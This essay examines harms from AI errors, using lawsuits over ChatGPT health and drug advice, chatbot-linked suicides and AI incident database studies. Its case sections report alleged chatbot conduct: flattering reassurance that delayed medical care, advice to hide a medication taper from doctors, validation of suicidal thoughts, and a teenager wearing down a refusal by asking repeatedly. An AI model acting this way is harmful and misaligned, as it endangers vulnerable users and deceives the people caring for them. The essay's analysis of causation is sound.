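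On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved passengers. According to the website's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought return flights to Toronto for C$1,630.36, applied six days after the conversation, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

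Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

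To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. Rivers accepted all five, and also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The sum is far too small to count as serious harm, but the chain of events is unusually clear because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, dated tickets and a known correct price. Rivers also placed responsibility on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a system, as distinct from the *provider*, which supplies it. In the health cases below, OpenAI is both deployer and provider.

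The case may not involve AI in the current sense. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, and the conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The answer may have come from a rule-based program with an out-of-date script.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an American emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to leave, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric care. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the normal maximum. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter sedatives contained bromide.

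As he recovered, the patient told his doctors that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt for three months. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes his treatment. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well, without medication, two weeks after he left.

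The doctors could not see the conversation, so their account of it depends on the memory of a man who had just been psychotic. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and they say nobody will ever know exactly what it produced. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer contained a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

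This test shows only that he could have received such an answer. They also think the answer he read was probably about other uses, such as cleaning, in which case the chemistry may have been correct. Suggesting bromide without a warning was plainly an error if he had mentioned his diet, but if he had asked only about chemicals, the main mistake may have been his own. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, which state that its products are not for diagnosing or treating any condition.

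### Sam Nelson and a fatal combination

Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, used ChatGPT for schoolwork and, his parents later found, to ask about recreational drugs. He died in 2025 from a combination of Xanax (a sedative), alcohol and kratom (a herbal product with opioid-like effects), according to Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death*. His mother and stepfather sued OpenAI in May 2026.

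They allege that he asked how to manage nausea from kratom and that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, advised him to take Xanax without warning him that the combination could kill. If the logs support this, it is the most direct case here of a person dying after acting on bad advice. He was apparently trying to feel less ill and did not intend harm, though OpenAI would not have wanted ChatGPT used to plan drug-taking.

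OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and told Scripps News that the version Nelson used is no longer available. It added that ChatGPT initially refused to give any guidance on substance abuse but eventually gave some after further prompts. This is a limited defense, because it suggests that the model had a safeguard for this subject and that a teenager got past it by continuing to ask.

Alcohol contributed to his death, which complicates the claim, and the published accounts of the lawsuit do not show whether he had told ChatGPT that he was drinking. The claims in *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The family also wants a court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products. No ruling on the facts has been reported.

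### Scott Winters and six weeks of reassurance

Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, had chronic digestive and prostate problems, and felt that several doctors had dismissed them. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024. Its early answers about his health advised him to consult a professional, but these reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer and more personal, according to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). The complaint, which gives only his side, describes these events in 2025:

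- 4 June: Winters has a sudden dizzy spell at home and sends ChatGPT his blood pressure readings.
- 8 June: A worse spell forces him to stop preaching in the middle of a service. Emergency medical staff examine him and advise him that his condition appears stable.
- The following weeks: ChatGPT attributes the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encourages him to recover at home in a recliner.
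- 13 July: Hours after ChatGPT describes a tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous", he collapses with large blood clots in both lungs.

In one exchange, ChatGPT allegedly suggested that his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he should go to hospital, ChatGPT praised his "incredibly brave" choice and suggested that they did not understand it. His wife, who lived with him, is a registered nurse and was well placed to correct the advice.

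If the quoted messages are accurate, ChatGPT was sycophantic in a setting where that can be dangerous. But his lawyers selected these messages, and OpenAI may produce others in which ChatGPT urged him to get help.

One of his hospital doctors rejected the diagnosis of dysautonomia in a note that the complaint quotes. The doctors reportedly thought that the main clots had developed because he moved so little, and that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. These explanations imply different errors, though both could be partly true. If sitting still caused the clots, the advice to stay in the recliner helped make him ill. If he already had small clots in early June, ChatGPT misread a dangerous illness and its reassurance delayed his treatment, but the emergency staff had also missed the problem.

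*AI in Health Care*, an overview by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, states that Winters's doctors traced the clots to immobility that resulted from the chatbot's advice. The complaint attributes only the link between the clots and immobility to the doctors. Winters also stayed in his chair because he felt faint when he stood up, so he would probably have moved less than usual even without the advice.

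Winters filed his suit on 21 July 2026, seeking damages and an order for OpenAI to destroy or withdraw GPT-4o, as Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* reports. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care, according to IBTimes UK's *'God Is Still Holding Your Body Together'*. The case has since joined other suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. No court has decided whether ChatGPT caused his illness.

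### Bowen Wan and her epilepsy drug

Wan, a software engineer in Seattle, developed epilepsy at 14 and took lamotrigine to control it. In November 2025 Amazon told her she would lose her job. She worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. Bored Panda's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes* reports that in January 2026 she discussed reducing her dose with ChatGPT, which at first recommended that she consult her doctor.

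Her parents allege that GPT-4o then designed a schedule to take her from a full dose to none in about 25 days, and advised her not to tell her doctors. When she declined a blood test that could have shown the drug's level falling, it allegedly praised the decision. She died on or about 12 February, two days after her last dose. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), according to the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

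The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and counted at least 158 times when she expressed concern about the reduction, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). She described confusion, lost time and feelings like those that preceded her past seizures. ChatGPT repeatedly told her not to worry. The drug schedule looks like a false statement that she acted on, and the later replies look like reassurance that delayed care. By 2025 she was reportedly sending over 1,500 messages a week and speaking less to her parents, so emotional reliance may also have played a part.

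Her neurologist told the newspaper that he would not have considered taking her off the drug. He knew her history, so his statement is good evidence that the advice was wrong. The hospital doctor's note is similarly good evidence in Winters's case. Neither is a court finding, and the neurologist has an interest in defending her existing treatment.

Her parents sued on 27 October 2026. Their argument relies partly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Under those rules, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has less force. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard she needed.

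OpenAI called her death "incredibly heartbreaking". It said she had used an older model and that newer ones recognise urgent situations better. The company had not yet answered the suit in court when it became public. It had removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February, the day after she is thought to have died.

The point about newer models may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the old one did harm. It also doesn't fully reassure us about current products, because a Mount Sinai test cited by ArentFox Schiff found that ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies.

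### Suicides after long conversations

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man it called Pierre. He had become intensely anxious about climate change and had spent about six weeks confiding in Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. His widow showed the newspaper the conversations and said that without them he would still be alive. One of Chai's founders told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame the underlying open-source model, because the company had adjusted it to be more emotional, fun and engaging.

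Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, wrote in Wired in December 2022 that 2023 might well bring the first death by chatbot, and that it would be hard to prove what had caused it. The Belgian case fits that forecast quite well, since a death came to public attention within months and nobody has proved the cause. It does not confirm that a chatbot killed someone in 2023, because the evidence is a widow's belief and conversations that journalists read, and no court or official inquiry is known to have tested either. People had also been confiding in companion apps for years by then, so an earlier death could easily have gone unreported.

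Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after an emotionally intimate relationship with a character on another companion app, Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, brought the first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot. The parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado later sued the same company over her earlier death, by suicide, in November 2023. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, reportedly settled with five families in January 2026. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the Garcia case therefore ended before a court could decide what had caused her son's death.

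Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, first used ChatGPT for homework. His parents allege that it became a confidant that validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about how to act on them. He died in April 2025, and they sued that August. Their lawyer said he would prove to a jury that Raine would otherwise be alive, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Family blames Sam Altman, ChatGPT for teen son’s suicide* (2025).

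OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The replies directing him to seek help would not make a harmful reply correct, though they could make it less likely that the harmful reply decided the outcome.

### Whether these deaths belong with everyday errors

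People who treat the suicides as product failures point to safeguards that did not work. After the Raine suit, OpenAI said that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones because parts of the model's safety training may degrade, according to Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025).

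National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes a different kind of harm in the coordinated California cases, where the families mainly object to a product that pleased and validated people when it should have pushed back. It stresses that these cases have nothing to do with hallucinated facts. If a company tuned a chatbot to keep people talking, its agreeable replies may be what the company intended. OpenAI's account of the Raine case is closer to misuse, and a suicidal user arguably does intend harm, though to himself.

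The argument from misuse seems weak for a companion app, which is evidently meant for intimate conversation, and not much stronger for a general assistant that millions of people confide in, because talking to a chatbot while in distress is an expected use. A reply that encourages someone in danger is wrong even if it contains no false facts, much as a sepsis alarm is wrong when it fails to go off for a patient with sepsis. So if the quoted logs are fair, the chatbots made errors. But better factual accuracy would not have prevented those errors, and it is harder to show that they changed what happened, so it makes sense to count these deaths separately from cases such as Wan's.

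American courts have mostly been dealing with preliminary questions. One is whether a chatbot is a product, since product liability law generally covers only products. The families call ChatGPT a product, while OpenAI describes it as a software-based service. In Garcia's case, a federal judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025. Lawyers disagree about whether she decided that the app was a product. National Law Review reports that she treated it as one, while Mondaq reports that she left the question open. The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

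A California court has grouped twelve cases against OpenAI for joint handling, which does not decide their merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the first eight, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

More cases followed in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide and whose lawyers say he had no history of mental illness. Two other plaintiffs allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month over the design and marketing of ChatGPT.

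### How to judge cause in a single case

Each of the health cases requires proof that the chatbot's output led the person to do something and that this action caused the injury. Doctors can often determine whether the action caused the injury, but whether the output led to the action depends on what the person was thinking.

| Case | Record of the output | Medical evidence | Other possible causes |
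|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide | None, only the patient's memory | Very high bromide level; recovery after he stopped | His own plan to give up chloride |
| Nelson | Messages described by his family's lawyers | Death from three substances together | Alcohol; drug use that might have continued anyway |
| Winters | Messages quoted by his lawyers | Clots, probably from lack of movement | Dizziness that kept him in his chair; possible earlier clots |
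| Wan | More than 270,000 messages, reviewed by journalists | Death from epilepsy with little of the drug in her blood | The epilepsy itself; her own wish to stop the drug |

The timing of a chatbot conversation can rule it out as the cause of a harm, but rarely proves that it was the cause. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of active users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, which implies about 800 million users. More than 700,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the world's average rate, about 70,000 of them would do so each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have talked to it about their despair shortly before they died.

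Timing is more informative in Wan's case. She died about 27 days after the planned reduction began. SUDEP kills about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, which makes the chance of it happening in any particular 27-day period about one in 13,500. Her risk was probably higher because her epilepsy was severe. But a test after her death found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest effective level, and doctors have long known that stopping such drugs can bring seizures back. The reduction very probably contributed to her death. This evidence does not establish who was responsible for the reduction.

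*Chat logs* are the best evidence of the first link. They show what the person already intended, what the chatbot added and whether the person acted on it. But they can mislead. In the Raine case, OpenAI confirmed that the published logs were authentic but said they lacked the full context. Asking the chatbot the same question later is a poor substitute for a log, as the bromide case showed, because its answers can vary and are influenced by earlier messages.

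An injury can have several causes, so finding *other causes* does not rule out the chatbot. The chatbot's role is hardest to establish in psychiatric cases, because someone who is becoming unwell may use a chatbot more as a result. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) reported a case of new psychosis in a chatbot user, but wrote that it is still unclear to what extent such cases are new illnesses or existing ones getting worse.

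The hardest question is what each person would have done without the chatbot. Wan already wanted to stop her medication, but without a schedule and constant encouragement she might not have managed it or kept going through 158 worries. Winters had spent years researching his symptoms online before he tried ChatGPT, so he might have found a wrong diagnosis elsewhere. But an ordinary web page would not have answered him when his church told him to go to hospital. The man with bromism had studied nutrition and designed his own experiment, but his doctors think a medical expert would almost certainly not have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for a substitute for salt.

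Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. Their estates sued OpenAI separately. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate as a duplicate. He reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others and so caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm and so caused Soelberg's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

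Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is an easier standard to meet than scientific proof. Courts usually consider each element of a claim separately, so a family could win even if its whole account is more likely false than true. Suppose a jury thinks it 70 per cent likely that a chatbot's reply was defective, and 70 per cent likely that a defective reply would have changed what the user did. Each element meets the standard, but the chance that both are true is only 49 per cent. A verdict for one of these families would be important evidence that a chatbot caused harm, but it would not prove it.

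### What surveys and a hazard ranking add

Lawsuits overrepresent the most serious injuries and families who have lawyers, but a survey can also reach people who suffered less serious harm. In the Canadian Medical Association's 2026 survey on health and media, people who had followed health advice from AI were five times as likely to report harm as people who had not.

This association relies on what people said about themselves, and nobody checked their medical records. Sick people have more reason to ask a chatbot and more chances to have something go wrong. In an invented example, 10 per cent of ill people and 1 per cent of healthy people report harm, whether or not they use AI. If four-fifths of the people who follow AI advice are ill, compared with one-fifth of everyone else, reported harm will be almost three times as common in the first group (8.2 against 2.8 per cent), even though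 AI has no effect. The example does not show that the Canadian result is wrong, only how much of such a gap could come from illness.

Surveys can also miss harm because they can't include people who have died, and some respondents don't realize they are being harmed. Winters thought for weeks that ChatGPT was helping him, and would presumably have told an interviewer so in early July 2025.

ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. It warned that chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. In one of its tests, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode from a surgical device over a patient's shoulder blade, which could burn the patient.

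ECRI's experts rank hazards by judgement, considering how severe, frequent, widespread, hard to notice and preventable each one is. A new danger that hospitals can still do something about may therefore rank above an old one that has hurt more people, so the ranking does not mean that chatbots injured more patients than any other technology. The electrode answer came from ECRI's own testing, so it was a hazard and not an incident.

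More accurate counts would require a reporting system. The one for medical devices does not help much because general-purpose chatbots are not regulated as medical devices, so nobody has to tell the Food and Drug Administration when a patient blames one for harm. The bromide case became public because the patient's doctors chose to write it up.

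## What incident databases count, and why their counts disagree

The rules that make companies report car crashes and faulty medical devices do not cover most chatbots, face recognition searches or benefit systems. Comparing errors across all these fields therefore means relying on public collections of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news stories. Several research teams have sampled these collections, labelled the cause of each case and counted the labels. One team found that malicious use was the most common cause, two found that it was system failure, and another found that it was deploying systems in settings that did not suit them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams started from different cases and had different rules for how many causes a case could have.

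### How the three databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in November 2020. People submit reports, usually press articles, and editors review them and group all reports of the same event under one incident number. One purpose of this, according to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), is to keep differing accounts of an event. People described the events at Kenwood High School differently, for example. The paper also observes that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging or more sensational.

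The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) is another crowdsourced collection, with contributions from journalists. It covers controversies as well as harms and defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public.

The third collection is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses software to group news stories into events, without the manual review that the other two apply, and it covers hazards as well as incidents.

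The choice of database matters a great deal because the OECD monitor is much larger than the other two. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three in September 2026. They removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part in the harm, and combined duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two. A study that uses all three may therefore get about two-thirds of its cases from a program that sorts news stories.

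The AIID and AIAAIC also appear to share few incidents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used copies of both databases from June 2026, when AIAAIC had 2,249 records and the AIID had 1,505. Among 36 records with "agent" in the title, they found 30 distinct incidents, of which six (20 per cent) appeared in both databases. A wider search found 29 duplicates among 979 records, an overlap of about 3 per cent. The true overlap may be very small, or the search may have missed some duplicates. Either way, a researcher who uses only one of these databases probably misses most of what is in the other.

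Entries also vary in how much harm they cover. Some AIID entries describe a single event, while others follow a press account that combines several related events. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode, with any later lawsuits and investigations, as one incident. Under that rule, Robodebt, which involved hundreds of thousands of debts, and the search of Taki Allen would each count as one incident.

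Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the AIID and AIAAIC both record single events, so harms that build up slowly without a distinct event are unlikely to appear in either.

The dates are also less reliable than they look. Allmendinger and colleagues closely studied 1,901 of their incidents. For 1,036 of these, the records showed when the harm began. For the other 865, they had to use the date under which the database listed the incident. Sorting these incidents by date to find out which errors did harm first would therefore mean relying on the listing date for nearly half of them.

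### What each team sampled

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars and policymakers worry about whether AI is fair, explainable or open to misuse, but often assume that it works. Many of the systems the paper describes failed. New York's transport authority, for example, went ahead with a face recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent. A tenant-screening report wrongly gave Davone Jackson an arrest record. He lost a place in low-income housing as a result and spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter.

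To build their taxonomy, Raji and colleagues started with more than 800 AIAAIC cases and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021. A case stayed in if someone had presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven and if the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- *Impossible tasks*, such as inferring criminality from a person's appearance.
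- *Engineering failures*, in the design, the implementation or missing safety features.
- *Failures after deployment*, when a system meets conditions, attacks or interactions that it cannot handle.
- *Communication failures*, when a vendor overstates or misrepresents what a system can do.

The 283 cases are a good guide to how systems fail, but they cannot show how common failure is, because Raji and colleagues removed every case that did not involve a failing system.

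Velázquez and colleagues (2024) covered AI more broadly and used language models to label 639 incident reports by the type of harm, where it originated and who suffered it. Li and colleagues report that the vast majority of those incidents harmed the person interacting directly with the system, and that malicious use was a less prominent cause than in their own sample.

Their own sample covered only cases involving generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. They went through the AIID and AIAAIC by hand and found 499. They left out the OECD monitor because it is automatic and defines incidents more broadly. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 cases, and most of the harm fell on people who had never used the system. Fabrication, which they call hallucination, appeared in 56 cases. Another category, with 23 cases, was *improper use*, by which they mean using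 generative AI for work that requires professional training or has to meet industry standards, without properly reviewing its output.

Hoffmann used only the AIID but, unlike the other researchers here, drew a random sample from the whole database. AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200 sampled cases. Jiao and colleagues, whose child-safety study includes Kenwood, took most of their cases from the OECD monitor.

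Allmendinger and colleagues were interested in what companies tell investors, so they kept only the 1,901 incidents linked to a company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They classed 796 of these as system failures.

| Study | Cases | Labels per case | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | 283 from AIAAIC, kept because the technology failed | Categories built from the cases | A list of ways to fail, with no shares |
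| Velázquez and colleagues | 639, not limited to generative AI | Type of harm, origin and victim | Harm mostly to the person using the system |
| Li and colleagues | 499 on generative AI, from the AIID and AIAAIC | Every cause that applies | Malicious use, 198 (40%) |
| Hoffmann | 200 at random from the AIID | Every mechanism that applies | AI failure, 89 (44.5%) |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 involving children, 86% from the OECD monitor | One main cause | Failures of deployment and governance, 779 (59%) |
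| Allmendinger and colleagues | 1,901 linked to companies that file with the SEC | One type of risk | System failures, 796 (42%) |

Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent, in their SEC filings. The count excludes disclosures made elsewhere, so it does not prove that companies hid the rest. Tesla, for example, has to report many crashes to the car-safety regulator. It had also warned investors in general terms about accidents involving driver assistance before most of its incidents occurred. The figure does show that investors rarely learn about a particular incident from the company. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) similarly reports that developers and the organisations using AI disclosed little about 202 privacy and ethics cases in AIAAIC.

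### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann's categories are the most useful of these for separating everyday errors from everything else. Three of her six mechanisms are intentional (harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems), and the other three are unintentional.

*AI failure* covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. One of her examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. In one case, after an appeal had reduced a sentence, a judge admitted that the score had influenced him towards a harsher one. Such admissions are rare, and without one it is very hard to show that a score changed a particular sentence.

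*Failure of human oversight* occurs when the people who are supposed to catch a system's errors do not. Automation bias is one reason, but Hoffmann describes another in the case of NarxCare, a tool that gives patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions. However, many American states require doctors to consult the tool before they prescribe certain drugs, and in some states law enforcement can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licence therefore follow the score, and some patients in severe pain struggle to get medication. Training doctors to resist automation bias would not solve this problem, because a doctor may know that a score is wrong and still have good reason not to overrule it.

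*Integration harm* comes from putting a working system in the wrong setting. Starbucks used software that matched staff shifts to predicted customer numbers, which gave employees unstable hours at short notice. Chicago police used ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire. An evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and that officers took longer to reach people who had called 911. Integration harm does not require a wrong output, so it falls outside the definition of an everyday error.

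The relevant mechanisms are therefore AI failure and failure of human oversight. The 89 AI failures among the 200 cases are the nearest thing to an estimate of everyday errors in a general database. With a sample of this size, chance alone could move that share by about seven percentage points either way, so the true share in the AIID could be anywhere from a little under 40 per cent to just over half.

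Hoffmann could not decide whether another 48 cases were misuse or harm by design, because outsiders did not know which model was involved. Somebody meant harm either way, so at least 24 per cent of the cases in the sample were intentional. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) looked at the AIID when it held only 92 incidents, and put malicious intent at under 10 per cent if its examples were representative. The comparison is rough, but it fits the view that deliberate harm became much more prominent once anyone could generate a convincing fake.

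### One lawyer under six schemes

Suppose that a lawyer asks a chatbot for cases that support an argument, does not check them, and files a brief citing several that the chatbot made up. Li and colleagues had cases like this in their sample, so their row shows how they coded them. The other rows are inferred from each team's published categories, and the teams' own coders might classify the same events differently.

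| Scheme | Label for the lawyer's case | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Engineering failure | The model |
| Velázquez and colleagues | Probably interaction between human and AI | Both |
| Li and colleagues | Hallucination and improper use | Both |
| Hoffmann | AI failure and failure of human oversight | Both |
| Jiao and colleagues | Hallucination or improper use | Only one of them |
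| Allmendinger and colleagues | False or misleading information | The model |

Raji and colleagues deliberately focused on how the technology itself was connected to the failure, so their taxonomy has no category for a user, like the lawyer, who fails to check. Li and colleagues started with that taxonomy, found many incidents it could not describe, and added labels for how people use a system. They conclude that the harm required both the invented cases and the lawyer's failure to check them. That seems the best description of the event, and it shows that there were two chances to prevent the harm.

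Under the scheme of Jiao and colleagues, a coder must choose the failure most directly involved in the harm. (Their study covers only children, so the lawyer would have to be acting in, say, a custody dispute.) They would probably label the lawyer's case a hallucination, even though the lawyer's own failure, the filing, came later. In the Kenwood case, the principal's call and the armed police response both came after the software's mistake, and Jiao and colleagues still chose the software's lack of reliability as the main cause.

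Allmendinger and colleagues would most likely label the case as false information, which they treat as a system failure. Their categories also include overreliance and unsafe use, which a coder might choose instead. Whether the case appears in their count of 1,901 depends on which company made the tool, not on the error. The case would normally be excluded if the lawyer used ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not file with the SEC, but it could be included if he used Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini.

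### One cause or several

The number of labels allowed per case can change a ranking even when everyone agrees on the facts. Li and colleagues found 56 cases of fabrication by the model and 23 of improper use by the user, so at most 23 cases had both. If they had allowed only one label per case, the fabrication count could have fallen as low as 33 if they always chose improper use, and the improper use count could have fallen to zero if they always chose fabrication.

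Something like this seems to have happened in the child study. Failures of deployment and governance account for 779 of its 1,331 cases, which looks like strong evidence that people oversee AI badly. The three largest causes in that group are:

- violation of contextual norms, or using a system in a way that its setting makes inappropriate (398 cases);
- failure to comply with rules or regulations (227);
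- overreliance, or a design that misleads people into treating the system as human (146).

Together these make 771 cases, which leaves only eight for inadequate oversight. Jiao and colleagues recorded oversight problems in other cases too, but their method does not count contributing failures. At Kenwood, for instance, they listed the lack of human confirmation as a contributing failure. Poor oversight nearly always needs another error to cause harm, so allowing only one cause per case tends to undercount it.

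Allowing several causes per incident creates the opposite problem, because the shares can add up to more than 100 per cent. Some of Hoffmann's 89 cases may also involve poor oversight or misuse, so those mechanisms are not necessarily confined to the other 111. Her figure shows how often an AI failure contributed to the harm, not how often better AI would have been enough to prevent it.

### What disappears when a study covers only generative AI

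The restriction to generative AI excludes MiDAS, Robodebt, the wrongful arrests, the Autopilot crashes, the sepsis alarm and the alert at Kenwood. These include most of the gravest and best-documented cases of everyday error, so the finding that malicious use came first does not take them into account. Li and colleagues recorded only nine physical harms of any kind, including five deaths.

Even within generative AI, the ranking of causes depends on the type of output. Text systems produced 219 of the 499 cases, and fabrication was a prominent cause among them. Malicious use was the leading cause for images, video and audio. The typical case was a *deepfake*, a realistic fake of a real person, made for fraud, political deception or sexual humiliation. A deepfake that works as intended involves no wrong output. Malicious use is the leading cause of reported harm from generative AI overall,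 but much of that finding comes from fake pictures and voices, so we can learn little from it about the risk of trusting a chatbot's answer.

The same distinction may explain much of the disagreement about who gets hurt. Velázquez and colleagues found that harm mostly fell on users, while Li and colleagues found that it mostly fell on others. But in Li and colleagues' study, malicious and undisclosed uses caused most of the harm to others. Fabrication was the most frequent cause of harm to users. Without the deliberate harm, the two results look fairly compatible.

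The result from Velázquez and colleagues is still hard to reconcile with arrests and debts. Robert Williams never used the face recognition software that led to his arrest, and the people who received Robodebt notices did not run the averaging program. The result may depend on who counts as interacting with a system. A benefit claimant who fills in an online form could be considered either a user or a bystander.

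Both databases also contain only a fraction of the fabrications documented elsewhere. By about May 2025, Damien Charlotin had listed 129 court cases involving invented material, more than twice the number of fabrications of all kinds in the sample of 499. That sample may have closed some months earlier, which would explain part of the gap. General databases probably miss a much larger share of the errors that judges don't record than of those they do.

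### How far coders agree

Jiao and colleagues had two people label 150 cases separately. Their agreement on the main cause was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80, so this result only just reaches the tentative range. If the labels in the test sample were distributed like those in the final count, the two coders disagreed on just over a quarter of the cases. They then settled their differences by discussion, but another pair of coders might have settled them differently.

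Coders disagreed mostly over how to separate violations of contextual norms from failures to comply with rules, and improper use from malicious use. Both labels in each pair belong to the same broad group, so the group totals are probably more reliable than the counts for single causes. Jiao and colleagues rightly treat all their findings about causes as provisional. The second confusion is more serious for everyday errors, because it mixes carelessness with intent to harm.

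Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 1,331 cases. Jiao and colleagues attribute 138 of these mainly to a violation of contextual norms, 100 to malicious use and 78 to a failure to comply with rules. In one case of malicious use, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. If coders had labelled more of the 447 cases as malicious use, the gap between this study and the one on generative AI would be smaller.

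Allmendinger and colleagues got much higher agreement by using two Anthropic language models as coders. The models' agreement on the type of risk was between 0.88 and 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale. Two models from one company may well share the same biases, so their agreement alone is weak evidence that the labels are right. The main model also scored 0.92 across its labels against a human coder on 100 incidents, which is better evidence.

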